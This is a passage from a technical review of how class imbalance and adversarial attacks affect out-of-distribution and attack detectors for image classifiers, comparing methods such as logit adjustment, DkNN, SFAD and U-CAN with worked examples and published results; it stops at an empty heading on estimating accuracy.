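| How much more common such photographs are among birds than among frogs | Answer and score, unequal classes | Answer and score, equal classes |
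|---|---|---|
| 55 times | Frog, 0.90 | Bird, 0.98 |
| 100 times | Frog, 0.83 | Bird, 0.99 |
| 2,000 times | Bird, 0.80 | Bird, 0.9995 |

With unequal classes, the network misclassifies the first two birds with high scores. It classifies the third correctly, but with a score below 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would flag it. A photograph would reach 0.9 as a bird only if photographs like it were at least 4,500 times more common among birds than among non-birds.

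Logit adjustment removes the lead by subtracting the class term again:

$$p^{\text{adj}}_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x) - \tau \ln \pi_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x) - \tau \ln \pi_j}}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls the strength of the correction. At $\tau = 1$, the formula turns the middle column of the table into the right-hand one.

If birds are as rare in use as they were in training, the unadjusted scores are right, and 83 per cent of the photographs like the second one do show frogs. The adjustment makes sense when the classes are about equally common in use, or when missing a bird is much worse than missing a frog.

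The formula also can't make up for what the network never learned about birds from 20 examples. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, altered so that the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. A form of logit adjustment raised accuracy on tail classes from 12.1 to 28.4 per cent, still well below the 45.6 per cent for all classes.

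### Neighbours from the wrong class

Methods that examine an input's surroundings may have no examples of the rare class to compare it with. A random reference sample of 100 from the 10,020 photographs contains 0.2 birds on average, and about 82 per cent of such samples contain none, in which case the detector compares a new bird only with frogs.

This can make an ordinary bird look like an attacked image. Suppose a bird has 19 other birds at distance 1, and the nearest frogs are at distance 5. If the reference sample includes all 19 birds, the 20 nearest neighbours are those birds and one frog, and the LID is 0.7. If the sample includes none of them, and ten of the 20 nearest frogs are at distance 5 and ten at distance 6, the same bird's LID is 11.0, which is higher than the 9.0 calculated earlier for an attacked frog in a small sample.

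A larger reference sample helps only up to a point. Even in the full set, each bird has only 19 other birds, so at least 81 of its 100 nearest neighbours are frogs. With 10 neighbours, all of them could be birds, but a group of 20 variants of one attacked picture would then look just as normal. A small valid class and a group of similar attacks can have exactly the same geometry, in which case no choice of $k$ separates them.

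HDBSCAN has the same problem with its minimum cluster size. A map of 600 photographs drawn at random would contain about one bird, which HDBSCAN could only treat as noise or put in the frog cluster. Both data sets in Newen and Müller's tests have classes of equal size, so the published precision figures don't show how often Unsupervised DeepView would flag valid members of rare classes.

Density, which Sun and colleagues use to score outliers, has a similar weakness because it averages a kernel over all training examples. Suppose the kernel is 1 for similar photographs and 0 for all others. A typical bird, similar to all 20 training birds, has a density of 20/10,020, or 0.002. An unusual frog, similar to only 20 of the 10,000 training frogs, has the same density, so no threshold can accept the bird and flag the frog. Sun and colleagues set their threshold at the lowest density of any training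 example, which would accept both. Averaging within each class would give the bird a density of 1 and leave the frog at 0.002.

### Class centres estimated from few examples

Some detectors measure an input's distance to the nearest class centre instead of its distances to neighbours. The Mahalanobis distance also allows for the shape of each class, so that a step counts for less in a direction in which the class varies a lot:

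$$s(x) = \min_c\,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

Here $h$ is the input's representation, $\mu_c$ is the average representation of class $c$, and $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the class varies in each direction.

In *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) identify two reasons why this fails for rare classes. First, with $n_c$ examples, the covariance matrix can describe variation in at most $n_c - 1$ directions. Twenty birds give at most 19 directions, while a representation may have hundreds, and the class appears not to vary in the rest. Second, the length of the representation depends on class size. In the networks they plotted, representations of tail classes were 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as those of head classes, so part of the distance reflects how common a class was in training.

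Their repair scales every representation to length 1 and estimates one covariance matrix from all the classes together. They tested how well the distance separated unfamiliar images from images of the known classes, using a simply trained network and a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10. The original distance had an AUC of 0.465, slightly worse than guessing. Sharing the covariance matrix alone gave 0.454, equalising the lengths alone gave 0.777, and doing both gave 0.857. The energy score, a simpler method that uses only the logits, reached 0.851 on the same network, so in this case the repaired distance was barely better.

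Small classes also make distances less stable. Lee and Kang asked how much a detector's score for one input would change if someone had collected a different reference sample of the same size. For a distance to the nearest class centre, the standard deviation is roughly

$$T \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_c}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the class in the direction of the input. With a spread of 1, this is 0.01 for the 10,000 frogs and 0.22 for the 20 birds. If an input's score is 0.2 below the threshold, a new sample of frogs would almost never reverse the decision, but a new sample of birds would do so about 19 per cent of the time.

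On the skin-lesion images, their full formula, which adds a term for the distance to the centre of all the data, explained 92 per cent of the variation in this instability. When they replaced each class's count with the average count, it explained only 28 per cent. To check that the effect came from class size rather than the kind of lesion, they also assigned the counts at random to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the effect remained. However, a detector can be stable and still wrong if it makes the same mistake with every reference sample.

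### False alarms concentrated in one class

An overall false-alarm rate can hide what happens to a rare class. Suppose a detector flags 90 of 10,000 harmless frog photographs and 10 of 20 harmless bird photographs. Its overall false-alarm rate is about 1 per cent, but the rate is 0.9 per cent for frogs and 50 per cent for birds. If it flagged every bird, the overall rate would rise only to about 1.1 per cent.

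AUC hides the problem in the same way, because the overall value is an average over the classes of the harmless inputs:

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_c w_c\,\text{AUC}_c$$

The weight $w_c$ is class $c$'s share of the harmless inputs, and $\text{AUC}_c$ is the detector's AUC for separating bad inputs from harmless inputs in class $c$. With an AUC of 0.99 for frogs and 0.5 for birds, the overall AUC is 0.989, although the detector does no better than chance on birds.

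The harm depends on what happens to the flagged inputs. If a person labels them for further training, the flagged birds are useful because the network needs more examples of birds. If the system rejects them, it gives no answer for half of all birds.

### Tests with long-tailed training data

Wang and colleagues measured how class imbalance affects the detection of unfamiliar images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and again on a long-tailed version in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. They then mixed the normal CIFAR-10 test images with images from six other collections. Each CIFAR-10 class had the same number of test images, so the classes that were rare in training counted as much as the common ones.

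They did this with six detection methods, three of which appear below. Outlier exposure trains the network on extra images from outside the known classes and teaches it to give every class the same score on them. NTOM puts such images in an additional class. The false-alarm columns give the percentage of images from known classes that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

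| Method | AUC, equal classes | AUC, long-tailed | False alarms (%), equal classes | False alarms (%), long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | 0.859 | 0.723 | 52.5 | 66.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.967 | 0.899 | 14.6 | 34.8 |
| NTOM | 0.969 | 0.929 | 15.0 | 29.0 |

All six methods got worse, and false alarms roughly doubled or tripled for every method that trained on extra images. Some of this may be because the network had less training data overall, since making CIFAR-10 long-tailed means removing images from most of its classes.

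A plot of the representations supports the view that class size matters. After long-tailed training with outlier exposure, unfamiliar images overlapped heavily with rare classes such as horses and ships, but stayed apart from common ones such as airplanes. Miao and colleagues measured the difference by testing common (head) and rare (tail) classes separately. The table gives the AUC for outlier exposure and for their method, COCL.

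| Training data | Method | Tail classes | Head classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 0.826 | 0.960 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | COCL | 0.919 | 0.963 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 0.641 | 0.844 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | COCL | 0.749 | 0.877 |

Like NTOM, COCL learns an extra class for outliers. During training, it pulls each tail image towards a learned centre for its class and away from the outliers. It pushes outliers away from the head classes because networks trained on long-tailed data also tend to assign unfamiliar images to head classes with high scores. Most of COCL's improvement on CIFAR-10 came from the tail classes.

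The method that Wang and colleagues proposed, PASCL, separates only the tail classes from the outliers, on the grounds that head classes are already easy to tell apart from them. It lowered false alarms on long-tailed CIFAR-10 from 34.7 to 33.4 per cent, a small gain. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, went further with RSCL. It adjusts the strength of the pulling and pushing to the size of each class, and it selects extra images by whether they resemble head classes, tail classes or neither. They report these percentages of false alarms, again with 95 per cent of unfamiliar images caught:

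| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | 75.2 | 83.2 | 90.2 |
| PASCL | 33.0 | 67.7 | 86.8 |
| COCL | 34.4 | 67.9 | 86.1 |
| RSCL | 27.7 | 62.9 | 73.0 |

Even the best method flags nearly three quarters of the known ImageNet pictures at this threshold. The ranking in the table is also less certain than it looks. Feng and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.747 for COCL on CIFAR-100, but Miao and colleagues had reported 0.783, which is higher than RSCL's 0.761. The two teams used different extra images, and the choice of images may matter as much as the choice of method.

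False-alarm figures from different papers aren't always comparable. Miao and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of the known images, then measure the percentage of unfamiliar images that are also accepted. By that measure, PASCL scores 42.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues reported 33.4 per cent, although both papers give PASCL an AUC of 0.910.

Collecting suitable outliers is a burden, and some newer methods try to avoid it. *VMF-GOS* (2026) generates artificial ones. In *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) instead use the relations between images, which they link in a graph based on a pretrained model's representations. Still, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes research on unfamiliar inputs under class imbalance as limited.

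### Attacks on a rare class

Class imbalance should also affect attacks, although the tests above used only unfamiliar images. In the simple network from the start, shifting 3,000 pixel values by $\delta$ each changes the difference between the logits by $300\,\delta$. With equal classes, the third bird in the first table has a lead of ln 2,000 = 7.6 over "frog", so an attacker has to shift every pixel value by 0.025, or about 6.5 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. With unequal classes, the lead is only 1.4, and about 1.2 steps are enough. A shift that small might hardly change the image's distances to other photographs.

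Making the classifier mistake a frog for a bird becomes correspondingly harder. Logit adjustment removes this difference, so birds become harder to attack and frogs become easier. A real network is more complicated, but the class term shifts its decision boundary in the same direction.

Detectors that use the size of the logits may also work less well on rare classes. Chyou, Su and Hsu (2023), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Detection without Extra Model*, flag an image as attacked if its highest logit is too low. They found that after normal training, images from classes the network classifies less accurately have lower logits for their true class, which makes normal images from those classes harder to distinguish from attacked ones. They therefore changed the training so that each class contributes equally. The classes in their dataset, CIFAR-10, are equal in size, but rare classes are usually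 among the less accurate ones, so the problem would probably be worse in long-tailed data.

### Corrections and the labels they need

One correction is to set a separate threshold for each class, for example one that flags 1 per cent of that class's valid members. This requires harmless examples whose true classes are known, and 20 birds are too few to reach a rate of 1 per cent. The strictest threshold that can be set from them is their most extreme score, which a new bird would exceed about 4.8 per cent of the time (once in 21). There is also a 12 per cent chance that the actual false-alarm rate at this threshold is above 10 per cent.

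Another option is to balance the reference sample. A random sample would need about 5,000 photographs to contain ten birds on average, but someone who knows the classes can pick ten directly. *SupLID*, the method for road scenes, balanced its sample by taking 400 patches from every class. However, using fewer examples of a common class makes its estimates less stable. By Lee and Kang's formula, reducing the frogs from 10,000 to 20 would make distances to their centre 22 times less stable. Keeping all the frogs and averaging within each class avoids this, but the estimates for birds remain unstable.

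Adjusting the scores requires only the class counts from the training data, but it doesn't combine well with every detector. In tests by Miao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, adding logit adjustment to outlier exposure lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.898 to 0.895, while adding it to a network with an outlier class raised the AUC from 0.899 to 0.916. This may be because outlier exposure trains the network to give unfamiliar images equal scores for every class, and the adjustment makes those scores unequal. In the frog-and-bird network, adjusting two equal scores of 0.5 would produce a "bird" score of 0.998.

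COCL avoids this by including the outlier class in the formula with a share of 1, so its logit stays the same while the logits of rare classes rise. Suppose an image of a bird has logits of 3 for "bird", 0 for "frog" and 5 for "outlier". The adjustment raises the "bird" logit by 6.2, which lowers the outlier score from 0.88 to 0.01. The bird is no longer wrongly flagged as an outlier, but an unfamiliar image with the same logits would also go unflagged.

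These corrections don't require the true class of a new input, but they all use classes or class counts from earlier data. If someone has only a trained classifier and unlabelled inputs, using the predicted classes instead would be circular, because the search is meant to find wrong predictions.

Suppose a classifier recognises 16 of the 20 birds but also labels 50 of the 10,000 frogs as birds. Of the 66 photographs it labels as birds, 50 are frogs. If the analyst flags the lowest-scoring 1 per cent of each predicted class, they will select about 100 predicted frogs, of which at most 4 are errors, and at most one predicted bird. A reference sample with 50 photographs from each predicted class would include about 38 frogs labelled as birds, so another mislabelled frog could easily have similar neighbours there. The predicted share of birds would also be 0.66 per cent, more than three times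 the true share, which would make the logit adjustment too weak.

Predicted classes are safer when the goal is to measure the classifier's habits. Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, ran a trained network on 300,000 extra images from outside its classes and counted how many it assigned to each class. They then trained it further, with a larger penalty for extra images that resembled the classes it chose most often:

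$$Z(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\,q_k$$

$q_k$ is the share of extra images that the network assigned to class $k$. If it assigned 90 per cent of them to "frog", an extra image with a "frog" score of 0.8 has a $Z$ of 0.74, and one with a score of 0.2 has a $Z$ of 0.26. The penalty grows with $Z$.

Giving the larger penalty to classes the network chose often lowered false alarms from 33.8 to 30.6 per cent on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and from 64.5 to 61.2 per cent on long-tailed CIFAR-100. Reversing the weights, so that rarely chosen classes got the larger penalty, raised false alarms on CIFAR-10 to 39.8 per cent. The predictions on the extra images were all wrong by design, but this did no harm because Choi and colleagues only needed to know which classes the network favoured.

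## How well do detectors built only from clean data recognise attacks?

A detector built only from clean data learns how a classifier behaves on ordinary inputs and flags any input on which the classifier behaves differently. Unlike the LID detectors described earlier, it never trains on attacked images, so it may flag harmless but unusual inputs or miss an attack that leaves the measured behaviour unchanged.

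The 2021 review by Aldahdooh and colleagues sorts these detectors by what they measure. Some compare an input with a simplified or denoised copy of itself. Others fit statistical models to clean data, train additional classifiers on the network's layers, or look for unusual activation patterns. One detector, UnMask, checks whether the parts it finds in an image match the predicted class, so it would reject a picture classified as a bird if it found bicycle parts.

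### Setting the threshold

Each of these detectors computes a score that should be higher for attacked inputs in some detectors and lower in others. If attacked inputs should score higher, the designer sets a threshold by scoring clean images that were not used in training and choosing a permitted false-alarm rate. With 1,000 images and a permitted rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, roughly the 99th percentile. A new clean image then has a 10 in 1,001 chance of exceeding it. Because the 1,000 images are only a sample, the actual false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent.

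This holds only while new clean images resemble the old ones. Suppose the clean scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts the threshold at 2.33. A new camera that raises every score by 0.5 would increase the false-alarm rate to 3.4 per cent, and one that raises every score by 1 would increase it to 9.2 per cent.

The designer also can't work out from clean data how many attacks the threshold will catch. If attacked images have a mean score of 3 and the same spread as clean ones, the detector catches 75 per cent of them. If their mean is 1, it catches 9 per cent, and if the attack lowers the scores, it catches almost none.

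A detector's actual false-alarm rate can differ from the permitted rate even in a controlled test. When Aldahdooh and colleagues compared detectors, they set MagNet to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and measured 0.8 per cent on the test images. They set SFAD to 10 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and measured 16.4 per cent.

### Comparing an input with a simplified copy

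Feature squeezing removes detail from an image and checks whether the classifier's prediction scores change. With several ways of simplifying the image, $q_1, q_2, \dots$, the detector's score is the largest change:

$$s(x) = \max_j \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|p_k(x) - p_k(q_j(x))\big|$$

The measured change in the prediction scores is 0 if they stay the same and at most 2. For CIFAR-10, the review used three simplifications: reducing the 256 levels of each colour to 32, replacing each pixel value with the median of a small neighbourhood, and applying a denoiser.

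The method works if simplifying an image removes the attack but keeps the picture. In the earlier example of the simple 3,000-pixel network, the attack on the frog photograph D changed the logit difference by 8.1, from 4.6 in favour of "frog" to 3.5 in favour of "bird". Suppose we average each pixel with three neighbours. If the attack's changes to neighbouring pixels have unrelated signs, about a quarter of its effect remains, or 2.0. If the photograph itself is smooth enough to keep its 4.6, the difference becomes 2.6 in favour of "frog". The "frog" score rises from 0.03 to 0.93, and $s(x)$ is 1.8.

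Reducing the number of colour levels would not expose the same attack. The 32 levels are about 8 steps apart, so a shift of 7 steps moves most pixel values by a whole level and leaves the rest unchanged. After this rounding, the average shift is still 7 steps, and the network still classifies the image as a bird. For MNIST's handwritten digits, the review used only two levels. Most pixels in those images are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding removes even a shift of 80 steps.

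MagNet trains an autoencoder on clean images, then flags an input if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly or if the classifier's scores for the input and its reconstruction differ too much. The review tested only the reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10, this check caught every image under a single-step attack that changed each pixel value by up to 32, but only 3.1 per cent when the limit was 16 and 0.7 per cent when it was 8. The 0.7 per cent rate is no better than chance, since the check also flagged 0.8 per cent of the clean images.

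Apart from the labels that trained the classifier, feature squeezing and MagNet need neither class labels nor attack labels.

### Comparing layers with labelled neighbours

An attack turns a small change in the input into a large change in the output, so an attacked image often resembles its true class in the early layers and the wrong class in the late ones. Deep k-nearest neighbours, or DkNN, looks for this inconsistency. Nicolas Papernot, who developed it with Patrick McDaniel, describes the procedure with a co-author in a blog post (Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*):

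1. At each layer, the program finds the $k$ training images whose representations are closest to the input's.
2. For each class, it counts how many of these neighbours, over all layers, belong to a different class.
3. It compares this count with the counts for a separate set of labelled images, the calibration set, each checked against its true class. The share of calibration images with a higher count is the class's p-value.
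4. It answers with the class that has the highest p-value, and it reports that p-value as the answer's credibility.

Suppose we check three layers and five neighbours per layer. The neighbours of the attacked frog D are five frogs in the first layer, three frogs and two birds in the second, and five birds in the third. Seven of the 15 neighbours are not frogs, and eight are not birds. If 40 of 1,000 calibration images have more than seven neighbours from a different class than their own, and 25 have more than eight, the p-value is 0.04 for "frog" and 0.025 for "bird". DkNN correctly answers "frog", but with a credibility of only 0.04.

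The threshold follows from the calibration. If the program also counts ties in the third step, as is usual, at most about 5 per cent of new clean images will have a credibility of 0.05 or less, again assuming that they resemble the calibration images.

In Papernot and Frosst's results for traffic signs under a many-step attack, the network gave most of the attacked images a prediction score above 0.9, while DkNN mostly gave them a credibility of around 0.2. A network trained on digits was also often confident about pictures of letters, but DkNN gave them consistently low credibility. DkNN needs no attacked images, but it needs the true classes of both the training and calibration images.

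### Several tests at once

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) combine several detectors in *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (SFAD), in the hope that another will catch an attack that one misses. They train three extra classifiers, each on the output of one of the network's last three layers, and a fourth that takes the prediction scores of these three as input.

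Each of the four also has a selection output, which learns when to withhold an answer. The training loss for this part is

$$L = r + \lambda \max(0,\, c - \phi)^2 ,$$

where $r$ is the average loss on the accepted images, $\phi$ is the share of images accepted, and $c$ is the share it should accept. Without the second term, the classifier could lower its loss by accepting only the easiest images. The CIFAR-10 version used $c = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 32$, so accepting 85 per cent of the images adds 0.08 to the loss and accepting 60 per cent adds 2.88.

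SFAD flags an image if a selection output is too low, the fourth classifier's maximum score is too low, or the fourth classifier and the original network predict different classes. The thresholds are set using clean images, 10 per cent of which may be rejected. Training the four classifiers requires class labels but no attacked images.

The accuracy figures in the SFAD paper are higher than its detection rates because they also count attacked images that the detector missed but the network classified correctly. Such images contributed 77 points of the 99.96 per cent accuracy for the weakest single-step attack on MNIST, and 20 points of the 90 per cent for the Carlini and Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. Accuracy is a fair measure of how well the whole system handles attacks, but most of the MNIST figure comes from images on which the attack failed.

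Accuracy averaged 65 per cent under the many-step attack on CIFAR-10. The disagreement test caught only 0.3 per cent of these attacked images, probably because the extra classifiers take their inputs from the last layers of a network that the attack has already fooled. A high-confidence version of the Carlini and Wagner attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 56 per cent.

### The comparison of 2021

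The review by Aldahdooh and colleagues tested five clean-data detectors under the same conditions, using only attacks that had fooled the classifier. Three are described above, and the other two are deep neural rejection (DNR) and NIC. DNR uses class labels to train support vector machines on the classifier's last layers, and rejects an input if their combined confidence is too low. NIC fits a model of clean activations at every layer and another of how predictions change from one layer to the next. The table gives the average percentage of attacked images each detector caught when the attacker had full access to the classifier but didn't know about the detector.

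| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 94.6 | 43.9 | 35.1 | 28.6 | 5 |
| MagNet | 78.7 | 10.1 | 40.4 | 1.2 | below 1 |
| DNR | 67.2 | 27.2 | 34.5 | not tested | 10 |
| SFAD | 90.0 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 35.5 | 11 to 16 |
| NIC | 99.8 | 78.7 | 85.7 | 100 | 10 |

Except for NIC, the detectors did far worse on colour photographs than on digits, so a good result on MNIST alone is weak evidence. The detectors' false-alarm rates also differ too much to rank them strictly. MagNet, for example, might have caught more attacks with a looser threshold.

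Some detectors failed almost completely against particular attacks, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught 76 per cent of the images under one mild attack but only 0.2 per cent under an iterative attack that could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels. It flagged 5.1 per cent of clean images, about 25 times the rate for images under the iterative attack. Dropout uncertainty failed in the same way against strong attacks.

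The best detector also depended on the attacker. Against attackers who could only query the CIFAR-10 classifier, SFAD caught 93 per cent of the attacked images and NIC caught 58 per cent. Training on attacked images did not guarantee a better result. The LID detector was trained on each attack it was tested on, but in the main test on CIFAR-10 it caught 67 per cent of the attacked images, fewer than NIC.

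### U-CAN

U-CAN, published in 2025, is the method by Mizrahi and colleagues described earlier, which clusters each class's representations with small auxiliary networks. They attached 12 to 16 of these networks to each classifier, which itself stays unchanged. Each network compresses its layer's activations into a short list of numbers and scales the list to length 1, so every image becomes a point on a sphere. Each class $j$ has a learned centre on the sphere, at an angle $\theta_j$ from the image. For an image of class $y$, the training loss at one layer is

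$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)} + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}} .$$

This is the ArcFace loss, which comes from face recognition. The number $s$ controls how sharply the loss changes with angle, and $m$ is a margin that makes the task harder than ordinary classification. Suppose the margin is 30 degrees and a frog image lies 40 degrees from the frog centre and 60 degrees from the bird centre. The image is already closer to the right centre, but the loss treats its angle to the frog centre as 70 degrees, so training keeps pulling it towards that centre. This produces tight, well-separated classes.

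U-CAN relies on a separate detector, either DkNN or DNR, to recognise attacks. The researchers choose a depth in the network by how well the layers from there onwards separate the classes of validation images, then pass those layers' outputs to the detector. Training needs classes or stand-in identities but no attacked images.

The tests covered three kinds of network (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and an image transformer) on three data sets: CIFAR-10, photographs of 45 kinds of mammal, and six classes from ImageNet. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, for attacks that change each pixel value by up to 16 steps. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks.

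| Detector | Single step | Many steps | Carlini and Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 85.8 | 85.9 | 64.8 | 62.5 |
| DkNN | 77.8 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 78.1 |
| DNR | 69.3 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| U-CAN with DkNN | 83.0 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 83.2 |
| U-CAN with DNR | 84.6 | 95.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 |

U-CAN improved both detectors on average, and the only method to beat it was feature squeezing, on the single-step attack. But a detector can score fairly high just by flagging every image. If half the test images are attacked, doing so gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 66.7%. Many of DNR's scores are within a few tenths of a point of that, which suggests that the test sets were balanced and that DNR often did no better than flagging everything.

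DNR's average combines such failures with near-perfect results. On the ImageNet classes under AutoAttack, DNR scored 66.4 with the transformer and 99.4 with ResNet-50. Adding U-CAN made DNR more dependable by raising the transformer score to 96.2, although it lowered the ResNet-50 score to 91.5.

The comparison also put feature squeezing at a disadvantage. With VGG-16, it had F1 scores as low as 2.7, although a threshold that flags every input would have scored about 66.7. Replacing its two lowest scores for the Carlini and Wagner attack with 66.7 would raise its average from 64.8 to 78.1, still below U-CAN's.

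The choice of thresholds is a more serious weakness. For every combination of detector, attack, network and data set, Mizrahi and colleagues report the threshold with the highest F1 score, and finding it requires knowing which images were attacked. A user with only clean data would have to set a false-alarm rate in advance and would probably get worse results. Even the best figure in the table would mean many false alarms in normal use. If precision and recall were both 0.955 on a balanced set, 4.5 per cent of clean images would raise an alarm. With one attacked image in 1,000, only about one alarm in 48 would be an attack.

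### Attacked images in "unsupervised" training

Chyou and colleagues flag images with unusual logits. They call their method unsupervised, but they use attacked images to train the classifier. Their loss pushes the logits of all the wrong classes towards the same value. An attacker should then be able to lower the true class's logit but not raise another, so an attacked image should have no high logit. To make this work, they attack 10 per cent of the images in each training batch.

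Without these attacked images, the method caught 23.5 per cent of a many-step attack on CIFAR-10 instead of 94.2 per cent. For DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change, the rate fell from 99.9 to 0.2 per cent. They defend the name by arguing that the training attack is weaker than the test attacks and has a different goal. By the review's definition the method is supervised, and its results without attacked images are the ones to compare with other clean-data detectors. The method also needs class labels, both for the loss and to set the thresholds, which they took from the test data.

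Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, study networks that classify every pixel of a street scene. They summarise each image by its average entropy, average margin and similar measures. Two of their detectors learn the normal range of these measures from clean images alone. A third, a logistic regression, also trains on images from one attack, which they leave out of the evaluation. All three use the same measures, so comparing them can show how much training on attacked images helps.

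### Attackers who know the detector

The attackers in the tests above ignored the detector. The review by Aldahdooh and colleagues also describes attackers with limited knowledge, who know what type of detector is in use, and attackers with perfect knowledge, who know its design, training data and output. These attackers can target the detector's score, just as they can target a network's uncertainty. The review cites a study by Carlini and Wagner that defeated all ten detectors it examined, and later work that got past MagNet. In 2021, the review concluded that no robust detector existed.

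Designers often leave out attackers who know about the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues assume that SFAD's combination of tests would make such an attack very hard and leave the question to future work. Maag and colleagues assume that the attacker never learns about the detector. The U-CAN tests don't include an attacker who knows about the added networks. Their Carlini and Wagner attack used a confidence setting of 0, the setting at which LID detectors also did well.

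DkNN's designers tried to defeat their own method. They produced images of house numbers that DkNN assigned to a wrong class they had chosen, but many of these images had become ambiguous to people too. Sitawarin and Wagner later reported a stronger attack. Papernot and Frosst object that the images from this attack had low credibility, so a detector that checks credibility could still have rejected them.

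This dispute shows why an evaluation needs a strict definition of a successful attack. The attacked image must still show its original class to a person, get a wrong answer from the classifier and keep the detector's score below a threshold set beforehand on clean data. Researchers must design the attack for the detector under test and should try several strengths, since some detectors fail only against strong attacks. If every attempt fails, the detector may be robust or the attack may have been poorly designed.

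### Is detection easier than correct classification?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Florian Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting an attack can be only a limited amount easier than classifying the attacked image correctly. Detection seems easier because the detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust up to a distance $\epsilon$, meaning that it classifies a clean image $x$ correctly without flagging it, and for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, it either gives the same correct class or flags the image. We can then build a classifier that never flags images and is robust up to $\epsilon/2$. Given an image $z$, the new classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that the detector doesn't flag, and returns the class that the original classifier gives that image.

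If $z$ is an attacked version of $x$ within $\epsilon/2$ of it, the search will always find an image that the detector accepts, because $x$ itself is in range and accepted. Any image the search finds is within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$, and therefore within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Since the detector has accepted that image, its class must be the correct one.

No computer could carry out this search. For a CIFAR-10 image and a limit of 4 steps per pixel value, there are up to $9^{3072}$ images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. So the proof doesn't produce a usable classifier, and it leaves open whether a fast robust detector could exist for a task that has no fast robust classifier.

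This argument is still useful for checking claims. Suppose a system has an error rate of 20 per cent against every possible change of up to 8 steps, counting false alarms and ordinary mistakes as errors. Then, if we ignore computing time, there is a classifier with an error rate of at most 20 per cent against changes of up to 4 steps. If such a classifier would be far better than any known robust classifier, a weak attack in the evaluation is a more likely explanation than a breakthrough in detection. The argument doesn't apply to claims about attackers who are unaware of the detector, because those claims don't cover every possible change.

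## How can a flagged region be checked with few or no labels?

A search for uncertain or attacked regions produces a list of suspicious inputs, and someone then has to check whether the classifier is wrong about them. No general method can do this without labels, because the true classes could differ even when the inputs and prediction scores are the same.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a search flags 100 blurred photographs that the classifier labels as frogs. In one case, all 100 show frogs and every flag is a false alarm. In another, the pixels are identical, but 50 of the photographs show birds. A method without labels uses only the photographs and the scores, so it gives the same result in both cases and must be wrong in at least one.

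Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a formal version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assumed that the analyst knows the complete distribution of inputs and classes in the labelled past data and the complete distribution of the new inputs, which is more than anyone knows in practice. Even then, the analyst can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about what has changed, allows only one possible $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class $y$ for an input $x$. Anyone who knew those probabilities could build the best possible classifier, so working out the accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

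Every label-free estimate therefore depends on an assumption about how the data changed, and two such assumptions are common. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the class probabilities for each input stay the same. Under label shift, the classes become more or less common but the mix of inputs within each class stays the same.

For example, suppose the past data were half frogs and half birds. The background was green in 90 per cent of the frog photographs and 40 per cent of the bird photographs. A crude classifier labels a photograph "frog" whenever the background is green, and it was wrong on 25 per cent of the past data. In the new data, the share of green backgrounds has risen from 65 to 80 per cent.

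| Assumption | What it implies for the new photographs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 80% show frogs | 16% |
| Covariate shift | 31% of those with green backgrounds show birds, and 14% of the others show frogs | 27% |

The unlabelled photographs fit both rows equally well. Some changes also can't be detected from the inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, a 2026 paper, describes a case in which the inputs keep the same distribution while some of the true labels change at random. The classifier's accuracy falls, but its scores look the same as before.

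### Estimating accuracy anyway

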